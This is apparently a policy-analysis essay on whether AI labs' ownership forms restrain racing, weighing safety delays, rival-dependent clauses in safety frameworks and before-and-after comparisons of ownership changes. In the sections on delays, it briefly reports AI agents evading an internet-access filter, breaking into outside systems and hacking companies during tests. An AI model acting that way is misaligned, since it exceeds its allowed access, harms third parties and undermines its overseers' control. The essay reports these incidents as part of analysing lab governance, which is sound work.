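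But a delay can also benefit a lab. Suppose it costs the lab *C* in sales and position, brings it *B* in other benefits, such as good publicity or better protection of trade secrets, and makes its models safer by an amount the lab values at *V*. The lab will delay if *V* + *B* is greater than *C*, so an outsider who sees the delay can conclude only that

*V* > *C* − *B*

If a lab chooses a delay that costs $800 million and brings $500 million in other benefits, it must value the extra safety at more than $300 million. If the other benefits are worth $1 billion, even a lab that cared nothing for safety would delay. *C* is the cost the lab expected when it decided, which may differ a lot from the actual cost.

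### Five tests for a delay

- Was it voluntary? A lab that can't finish a model, or that a government stops, hasn't chosen to wait.
- How long did it last? Six weeks matter more when the next lab is two months behind than when it is a year behind.
- What did it cost? Internal deployment during the wait lowers the cost.
- Did rivals gain? Waiting while a close rival launches is strong evidence against racing. Waiting while the rival is also delaying costs much less.
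- Did an incident force it? After an accident, a lab may delay to avoid lawsuits or new regulation, which adds to *B*.

Many delays fail the first test. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that Amodei later said only that it would come "at some point". He gave no safety reason. Musk originally aimed to release xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but it came out about seven weeks later. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek postponed its R2 model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek appears to have publicly delayed a model for safety, so neither is in the table.

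| Delay | Voluntary? | Length | Cost to the lab | Did a rival gain? | Did an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first Claude, 2022 | Yes | At least three and a half months | Probably the lead in consumer AI | Yes, OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos, 2026 | Yes | Up to four months | Sales and part of a lead | Probably | No |
| OpenAI: training pauses, August 2026 | Yes | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | Training time | Unclear | Yes |
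| OpenAI: training pause, September 2026 | Yes | No end date announced | Training time | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Indefinite | An October launch | Yes, Anthropic | Yes |
| Meta: a Muse model, 2026 | Yes | Not public | Not public | Unclear | Possibly |
| Google: restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Unclear | About a month or more | Some sales | Unclear | Unclear |
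| Anthropic: next base model, November 2026 | Yes | At least six weeks | Little so far | Unclear | No, according to Amodei |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab delayed or withheld a model voluntarily. Mowshowitz writes that circumstances have sometimes forced Anthropic's choices, for better or worse, in ways that aren't obvious.

### What Anthropic gave up with the first Claude and Mythos

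Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it until March 2023. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei says an earlier launch might have set off an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. He thinks the delay gave the world a few more months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

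That cost is large in hindsight, but Anthropic may not have expected it. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, which had launched it as a research preview. Amodei says Anthropic could release its own model once someone else had started the race. This condition makes sense if the aim was to avoid starting a race, but such restraint ends as soon as one competitor launches.

Claude Mythos is a better test because Anthropic knew how strong the model was. In April 2026 it gave access only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have let anyone with a credit card attack nearly all the world's software. He takes Anthropic's word for this, partly because large technology companies cooperated and a bluff would soon have backfired.

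*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had first planned the release for February and took four more months to build safeguards. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Four months looks like an upper limit on the delay, because most of Anthropic's staff got an early version only in late February, and a public launch that month would have left almost no time for testing. Staff could also use Mythos while customers waited, so Anthropic lost less from the delay.

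R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) gives a shortage of computing power at Anthropic as another reason for the limited release. The company's chatbot had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours of outages. Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everybody, so it lost fewer sales by restricting it. The shortage therefore lowers *C*, though it doesn't contradict Anthropic's security argument.

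### Delays that followed incidents

OpenAI's delays in 2026 all came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

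KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Of OpenAI's delays, this one probably hurt its competitive position the most, because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier. About a month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz still considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next version arrived.

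OpenAI held back a model while its closest rival was ahead, which a strict version of the competition view wouldn't predict. But the incidents make it hard to attribute this to OpenAI's ownership form, since releasing a model that might exceed its instructions could have harmed any company more than waiting.

Meta and Google have given fewer details. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. KTVU reports that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test, but it is unclear whether that caused the delay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, and about a month later Mowshowitz described the model as still in its evaluation period. Google may have restricted access out of caution or because it lacked the capacity for a wider launch.

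Anthropic also had incidents in which four of its models reached live outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended some pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. Suspending a test guards against another break-in, but if the lab doesn't also delay the launch, it will release a model it has tested less.

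Anthropic still competed with OpenAI on launches. On 19 September, a week after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum since GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 came out three days after the article. This suggests that Anthropic's call for restraint didn't extend to a model it was ready to sell, though the launch alone doesn't amount to racing.

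### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic has delayed a model that it hasn't started to train. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the initial and usually longest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of the announcement.

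Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and it is also moving staff to safety projects.

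Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab with a three-month lead, it would be half of that lead. There are several reasons to think the real cost is lower:

- Anthropic kept selling new models. Tech Trenches notes that it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The postponed run would probably have produced nothing to sell for months.
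- The chips needn't be idle, since Anthropic could use them to serve customers in the meantime.
- The pause may fall at a convenient time. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and now wants to refine them. This is plausible, given the three newly trained models that METR saw.
- OpenAI had slowed down as well. Another commenter estimates that its safety problems cost it about the same amount of time that autumn.

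If the last point is right, Anthropic delayed when it had the best public model and its main rival was also behind schedule. The competition view predicts that labs will accept delays in just those conditions.

The delay may also have been disclosed before Amodei announced it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that on 26 October, before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new frontier model. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The dates fit, but the reasons differ somewhat, since Anthropic cited the theft of weights and intellectual property in the filing, while Amodei also mentioned alignment. Protection against theft also has commercial value, so part of the benefit belongs in *B*.

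Outsiders can't check the original start date or the new one. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is therefore better evidence of a delay than the essay is, if both describe the same delay.

Amodei also announced a trial waiting period, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

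The waiting period restricts internal deployment, which a delayed public launch doesn't. But 14 days is less than a quarter of even the shorter wait that Amodei wants from Congress. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety work, and Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about who would check the 14 days or record which projects used the new model. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could do both if the company shared its computing logs.

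### Anthropic's share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) relays the view that stronger safety measures increased trust in the company, but also mentions bargain hunting after the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that investors reward caution.

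Investors had several other reasons to buy. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Such additions trigger automatic buying by funds that track the indexes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a forthcoming Anthropic announcement on encryption. Technology shares also rose in general, with the Nasdaq index up 1.45% and Alphabet up 7.4%.

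The shares were already climbing before the announcement. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a rise of roughly 11% on the previous Friday. Economists usually isolate the effect of news by subtracting the price change they would have expected without it, which they estimate from the share's past behavior. Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading, and The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) describes how the price jumped at first, fell below the offering price and then recovered. That record is too short and volatile to provide a reliable estimate of the expected change.

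The delay was also too small to have a detectable effect on the share price. A loss of $0.8 billion, about a tenth of six weeks' revenue, would be less than 0.1% of the company's market value before the rise, which was roughly $1.2 trillion. Even a loss ten times as large would be undetectable in a stock that had moved 11% the trading day before. And if the delay was the one in the S-1, investors had already known about it for five weeks.

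Analysts' forecasts would be better evidence. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* expects the quiet period after the listing, when the banks' analysts don't publish research on the company, to end around 14 December. If the analysts then lower their 2027 revenue estimates and cite the delay as the reason, outsiders will have some idea of how much investors think the delay will cost.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

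Some labs have written down when a competitor's behavior would change their own precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may weaken its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the level of risk had changed and that weaker requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

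The argument for OpenAI's clause is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is freely available. If one lab's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, other labs prevent few attacks by refusing the same request. But a second unprotected model gives attackers an alternative if the first lab later adds safeguards. It also reduces the pressure on the first lab, which no longer stands out as reckless. OpenAI's precautions would then depend on a rival's conduct, much as they do in racing, though the trigger is the rival's carelessness rather than how close it is to OpenAI.

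Anthropic had a similar clause earlier, in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If leading labs are rarely more than a few months apart, it may seldom have such a lead. The November delay therefore probably went beyond what the policy required, and the decision depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

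Labs can also rewrite a condition before they have to meet it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for ASL-4.

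The other three labs' frameworks, as they published them in 2025, vary in how much they depend on rivals:

- Google DeepMind wrote in February that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
- Meta, in the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model is less likely to meet that definition if a rival's model already offers the same help, so Meta's threshold can effectively rise as competitors release more.
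- xAI set pass marks in August, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That pass mark doesn't depend on rivals, but xAI can change it.

Both mission-bound labs have written explicit exceptions for competition into their policies, and Google DeepMind, a division of a listed company, has one about as broad, so the policies don't divide neatly by ownership form.

### Whether mission-bound labs delay more

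OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the eight delays in the table, partly because outsiders hear more about those two labs. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September 2026, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. If Google had also postponed a training run, the public might never have found out.

Securities law adds to the difference because companies that sell shares in the US have to disclose risks that matter to their investors. A late model matters a great deal at Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, but would hardly affect Alphabet's or Meta's profits. The same six-week delay could therefore appear in Anthropic's filings but not in theirs.

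Incidents explain many of the other delays. All three of OpenAI's delays in the table came after its agents had escaped its control. If we exclude delays that followed an incident and those at Google and Meta, whose causes are unclear, three remain, all at Anthropic. OpenAI has older examples. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and in July 2025 it postponed a free, downloadable model for more safety tests and released it in August. Neither delay seems to have hurt OpenAI much.

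This record is decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes delays models without being forced to by an accident, but weak evidence that mission-bound labs in general do. Even Anthropic's delays may result more from its founders than from its ownership form. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, so in four of these five delays he had a senior role at the lab responsible. The exception is OpenAI's postponement in 2025.

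## What happened when a lab changed its ownership form

A lab that changes its ownership form while its leaders stay is more informative about the effect of ownership than a comparison between Anthropic and other labs. Anthropic has had both its founders and its charter since it began, so that comparison can't separate their influence. If a nonprofit lab tests each model for 40 days, then converts to an ordinary company under the same founder and tests for 30, the founder's caution can't explain the drop. Comparing the lab with its own past cancels out every trait that stayed the same, including traits nobody has thought to measure.

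The comparison can't separate the effect of the new ownership form from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. This is a serious weakness because labs tend to change form when they need a lot more money or have just been through a fight over control.

| Change | Date | What else changed around then | Indicators with data on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 | DeepMind's budget | None |
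| OpenAI creates a capped-profit company | March 2019 | Chief executive, first Microsoft investment | Almost none |
| Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | April 2023 | ChatGPT had just become popular | Release cadence, barely |
| xAI drops its PBC status | By 9 May 2024 | $6 billion funding round | Release cadence |
| OpenAI's business becomes a PBC without a profit cap | 28 October 2025 | Microsoft's terms, computing contracts | Release cadence, compute growth, some testing times, press reports, delays |
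| SpaceX buys xAI, then lists its shares | February and June 2026 | xAI's funding, a large rental deal with Anthropic | Release cadence, spending |
| Anthropic lists its shares | 19 November 2026 | $107 billion of new money | All six before, none after yet |

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI put its capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's *Our structure* says it did this to scale up research and deployment. Altman became chief executive at about the same time, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, so OpenAI's ownership form, leadership and funding all changed within a few months.

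The most useful evidence from that year is the staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI began in February 2019 and finished in November, eight months after it had created the new company. Taking on investors didn't make OpenAI abandon a cautious plan it had already announced. But no rival was about to overtake it, so it risked little by keeping to the plan, and we can learn almost nothing about racing from that choice. Labs also didn't yet publish system cards or say how long outsiders had tested a model.

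### The terms of OpenAI's 2025 conversion

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

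OpenAI's stated reason for converting was to raise money. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the new form would let the company raise the capital its mission required. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a completely normal company, but that this didn't suit OpenAI's mission. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to the November 2023 board crisis. If that is right, the crisis that exposed the nonprofit's weakness also led to the new form, and an outsider could easily confuse the effects of the crisis with those of the new form.

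The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions. Besides the Foundation's powers over directors and releases and the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

- The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board meetings and see whatever its directors see.
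- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must give up any seat on the company's board.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

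Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general can go to court if a dispute arises. But neither state's terms require OpenAI to test a model for a minimum time or to publish how long it tested one. OpenAI could halve its testing time and still satisfy every specific condition, unless the safety committee intervened.

Much of the nonprofit's power also predated the restructuring. California's memorandum describes the safety committee's right to approve decisions as consistent with earlier practice. The larger change was to investors' claim on profits, which went from capped returns to ordinary stock with no limit. Comparing OpenAI before and after October 2025 therefore mostly tests the effect of removing the cap. It can't show what would happen if a lab lost its nonprofit parent, as OpenAI had originally proposed.

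Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, OpenAI behaved like an ordinary company both before and after the restructuring, and we should expect little difference in its behavior.

The conversion also changed what the Foundation gains from growth. Under the cap, it would have received whatever was left after investors reached their limit. It now owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the conversion, and will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's structure page. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents this as a benefit because the Foundation can spend the money on curing diseases and making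 society more resilient to AI. But having good uses for the money also gives the Foundation a reason to want the company to win, and its directors also decide whether to slow the company down.

### A before-and-after comparison of OpenAI

OpenAI has enough release dates before and after its conversion for a worked example using release cadence. The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in OpenAI's intervals between releases and subtracts the change over the same months at a lab whose ownership stayed the same. This removes the effect of whatever was speeding up the whole industry.

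The intervals below are the number of days between the major releases counted earlier. Each interval belongs to the period in which it ended. The release dates stop in June 2026, so the second period covers eight months instead of twelve.

| Lab | 28 October 2024 to 27 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 168, 48, 113 | 98, 28, 84, 49 |
| Anthropic | 249, 87, 75, 55 | 56, 73, 70, 42, 12 |

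OpenAI's median fell from 113 days to 66.5, and Anthropic's fell from 81 to 56. The estimated effect of the conversion is

(66.5 − 113) − (56 − 81) = −46.5 + 25 = −21.5 days

At face value, the conversion made OpenAI release models about three weeks sooner than it otherwise would have. That fits the view that ownership form restrains racing, since removing a cap on profits should make a lab move faster.

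But the result doesn't hold under small changes to the method. In the next table, a negative number means OpenAI sped up more than Anthropic did.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all major releases | 113 → 66.5 | 81 → 56 | −21.5 |
| Median, without GPT-4.5 | 164.5 → 66.5 | 81 → 56 | −73 |
| Average, all major releases | 109.7 → 64.8 | 116.5 → 50.6 | +21 |
| Average, with the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 109.7 → 64.8 | 85.5 → 50.6 | −10 |

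Switching from the median to the average reverses the sign, mainly because Anthropic once went 249 days without a major release. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet during that gap but kept the name, so the counting rule excludes the update. Counting it reverses the sign again. Either choice about GPT-4.5 or the Sonnet update is defensible, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which releases to count.

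A more worrying check is to pretend that OpenAI converted in October 2024, a year early, when its ownership form didn't change. After that date, OpenAI's median interval fell from 189 days to 113 and Anthropic's fell from 108 to 81. This gives an estimated effect of −49 days, more than twice the size of the 21.5-day estimate for the real conversion. The method assumes that the two labs would have sped up by the same number of days without the conversion, but OpenAI's intervals were already falling faster. The 21.5 days are probably a continuation of that trend, or noise.

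The dates are also less clear-cut than they look in the calculation. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 16 days after the conversion, so it must have built the model under the old form. Its staff and investors had known for months that some conversion was likely, so they could have adjusted early.

### Why Anthropic is an imperfect comparison lab

Anthropic is the natural comparison because it sells much the same products as OpenAI and releases enough models. But the two labs are direct rivals, so if the conversion made OpenAI faster and Anthropic sped up to keep pace, subtracting Anthropic's change would hide part of the effect. This is the interference problem from the race model.

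METR dates an acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, the month of OpenAI's conversion, and attributes it mostly to the use of AI in research. This would make the conversion's effect look smaller than it was, unless OpenAI gained just as much from AI. Anthropic was also preparing to change its own ownership form by 1 June 2026, when Garfinkle (2026) wrote about its confidential filing.

Google's form stayed the same, so using Google instead avoids that last problem, and it gives an effect of −10 days. But Google had only two intervals in each period, and one of them was almost a year long.

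Indicators closer to safety don't show a clear break either. Just after the conversion, METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, which was within the range it had for OpenAI's models earlier that year. OpenAI accepted more delays in 2026 than in 2025, but those delays came after its agents escaped, so we can't use them to judge how the new ownership form affected its willingness to wait.

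### xAI's changes under one founder

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that the law required the company to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024, according to TipRanks, and didn't restore it when it later merged with X. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes the change, which became widely known only the following year, so xAI gave no public reason at the time.

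xAI's change is in one respect a better test than OpenAI's conversion, because the legal duty to the public disappeared while Musk stayed in charge, and hardly anyone outside knew about it and could react. xAI took 145 days between its first two major releases, and the median of the next four intervals was 140 days, so its release pace shows no sign of a change. But there is only one interval from before the change, and xAI raised $6 billion in the same month as the change. It also hasn't published outside testing times from either period. Because Musk had so much control, he may never have felt bound by the duty, in which case dropping it would change nothing.

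SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk's stated reason was computing power: he wrote that solar-powered satellites would "transform our ability to scale compute," according to SpaceDaily. xAI also needed money. Tech Times' *SpaceX Files for the Largest IPO Ever* (2026) reports that xAI took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and burned about $14 billion in cash, more than SpaceX's other businesses generated.

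SpaceX then listed its shares in June, and Musk kept more than 80% of the votes, according to TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Within five months, xAI had gone from a private company to part of a listed one, and Musk could still decide everything. The founder view predicts that this won't change racing, but outsiders have little data to test that so far. Only one interval between major releases spans the purchase, and it lasted 151 days, close to xAI's usual pace.

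Two changes will complicate any later comparison. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If SpaceX now releases AI models more slowly, it could be because it rented out chips it might have used itself. The listing also changed what outsiders can see, because listed companies have to publish quarterly and annual accounts. A prospectus discloses spending for earlier years, but companies don't retroactively publish testing times.

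### DeepMind's failed attempt to leave

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders wanted computing power and freedom from constant fundraising, and they reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. DeepMind had no products to release at the time, so none of the six indicators has a value for the years before the sale.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. One idea was a structure that nonprofits use, because the leaders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that April. The proposal would have been a rare case of a corporate division becoming something closer to a mission-bound lab under the same leaders. The failed talks show a selection problem, since a lab can change form only if those with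 power over it allow the change, and owners are less likely to allow one that would slow the lab down at their expense.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain didn't change DeepMind's ownership form, since Alphabet remained the owner, but it is still a useful comparison. DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 and never released it to the public. After ChatGPT's success, Google combined its two AI teams under Hassabis, saying that this would speed up its progress, and launched Gemini less than eight months later. Alphabet had tolerated a slow pace until OpenAI was selling a popular chatbot, then demanded a faster one. This fits the competition view well, though the merger also gave Hassabis's team more staff and computing power, and the faster pace counts as racing only if precautions also suffered.

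### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and two weeks is too little time to show any effect on how it builds or tests models. In its website notice of the confidential filing in June, Anthropic said only that the filing gave it the option to go public. The listing raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. All seven sell chips or computing capacity, so the listing also tied Anthropic more closely to its suppliers.

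The founders sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offering price but made up less than 2% of the founders' holdings, so their financial interest in the company hardly changed.

Legally, the listing benefited the founders more than the new shareholders. According to its S-1, Anthropic created the founders' special voting share just before the offering closed. The trust's power had been growing since 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The timing depended partly on how much money Anthropic raised, so a comparison that ignores fundraising could mistake the effects of having more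 money for effects of the trust, or the reverse.

A company might also change its behavior before it lists, either by rushing out a model to improve its results or by testing more thoroughly to avoid a scandal. May 2026 is probably the last month that preparations for the listing didn't affect much, but this is a guess. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Paying so much extra for speed could be a sign of racing, or Anthropic may just have run out of capacity for its customers, but public shareholders can't have caused it in either case.

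There is also no evidence that they caused the training delay Anthropic announced eleven days after the listing. According to WPXI, Amodei said the delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

The existing figures give a baseline for the next year:

| Indicator | Before the listing | What to watch until November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Release cadence | Median of 56 days in the first half of 2026 | Launches that Anthropic brings forward after a rival's announcement |
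| Testing time | UK AISI had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6 | The same evaluator's time with the next flagship models |
| Reports of compression | Few in the press | Complaints from staff, METR or other evaluators |
| Compute growth | $9.8 billion of computing expenses in the third quarter of 2026 | Quarterly spending, and further expensive purchases at short notice |
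| Safety share | About 6% of research computing power in one week of July | The same measure under the same definition |
| Costly delays | The first Claude, Mythos | Whether training starts in January, and whether Anthropic delays anything while a rival is ahead |

Testing time should be the most informative of these. If OpenAI is about to launch a better model and UK AISI still gets its usual time to test Anthropic's next one, the listing hasn't obviously made Anthropic race more. A single launch would be weak evidence, but at one release every 56 days Anthropic would make six or seven releases in the year, and some are likely to fall close to a rival's launch.

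Any pressure from the listing may come through employees before shareholders, who can't elect a majority of the board. Staff could sell some of their shares from the first day of trading, and they can now see how a delay affects their wealth. If more of them began to object to delays, outsiders might learn of it from leaks or resignations well before release dates changed.

OpenAI is the obvious comparison lab for the coming year because it is still private, but it is also preparing to list. It had filed paperwork to begin the process by June 2026, according to TPR, and is reportedly considering selling shares in 2027. These preparations could already be affecting its behavior, and once it lists, outsiders can no longer compare a listed Anthropic with a private OpenAI. Alphabet is unlikely to change its ownership form, but it owns part of Anthropic and publishes too little about its testing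 times to serve as the comparison instead.

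## Whether public data can isolate the effect of ownership

Anthropic's record before and after its listing can't separate the new ownership form from everything else that changes in the same year. A statistician would try to use every lab's releases at once, with an equation like this:

precautions = lab effect + date effect + *β* × rival pressure + *γ* × (rival pressure × ownership form) + error

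Each release supplies one observation.

- Precautions are what the lab did before that release, such as the number of days it tested the model.
- The lab effect is whatever stays the same about a lab, such as a habit of running every test twice.
- The date effect is whatever affects all the labs at the same time. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in early 2026. If tests became shorter at every lab over those years, the date effect would absorb the change.
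- Rival pressure is 1 when a rival is close and 0 otherwise. *β* is the change in an ordinary lab's precautions when a rival gets close.
- Ownership form is 1 for a mission-bound lab and 0 for any other. *γ* is how much a mission-bound lab's response to pressure differs from an ordinary lab's, which is the quantity we want.
- The error is everything else, such as a bug that makes the testers start again.

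Suppose an ordinary lab cuts its testing from 30 days to 15 when a rival is close, and a mission-bound lab cuts its testing from 40 days to 32. *R*, the fraction of precautions a lab gives up, is 50% for the ordinary lab and 20% for the mission-bound one. If we measure precautions as the logarithm of testing days, the ordinary lab's response, *β*, is ln(15/30), or −0.69. The mission-bound lab's response is ln(32/40), or −0.22, so the difference between them, *γ*, is 0.47.

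The logarithm matters because measuring the change in days can lead to the wrong conclusion. If a mission-bound lab cuts its testing from 60 days to 30 and an ordinary lab cuts its testing from 20 to 10, *γ* would be −20 in days, and the mission-bound lab would seem to race more. With logarithms, *γ* is zero because both labs halved their testing.

The equation has no separate term for ownership form because the lab effect already includes it, as long as no lab changes form. If a mission-bound lab tested for twice as long as its rivals in every situation, *γ* would still be zero.

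*γ* should be positive if ownership form restrains racing and close to zero if competition overrides ownership. If founders determine both ownership and pace, *γ* may be positive at first but fall to about zero once the equation controls for who leads each lab.

### Six labs and four traits

To control for the leader, we would add another term, rival pressure × leader, and do the same for market position and funding. The small number of labs then becomes a problem, because all of a lab's models combine into one estimate of how that lab responds to pressure. Six labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) would give us six responses, from which we would have to estimate five unknowns: the average response and the effects of ownership, leader, market position and funding.

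That leaves one degree of freedom, meaning one spare piece of information for judging how reliable the estimates are. An estimate then has to be 12.7 times its standard error to pass the usual 5% test, a threshold that hardly any real effect would meet. In a large sample, about twice the standard error is enough.

Of the six labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic are mission-bound, and they are also the only two that depend on AI customers and outside investors. If we record both traits as yes or no, each lab gets the same answer for both, so no amount of data from these labs can separate the effects of the two traits. All six labs also have a founder in charge, so we can't learn from them whether founders behave differently from hired managers.

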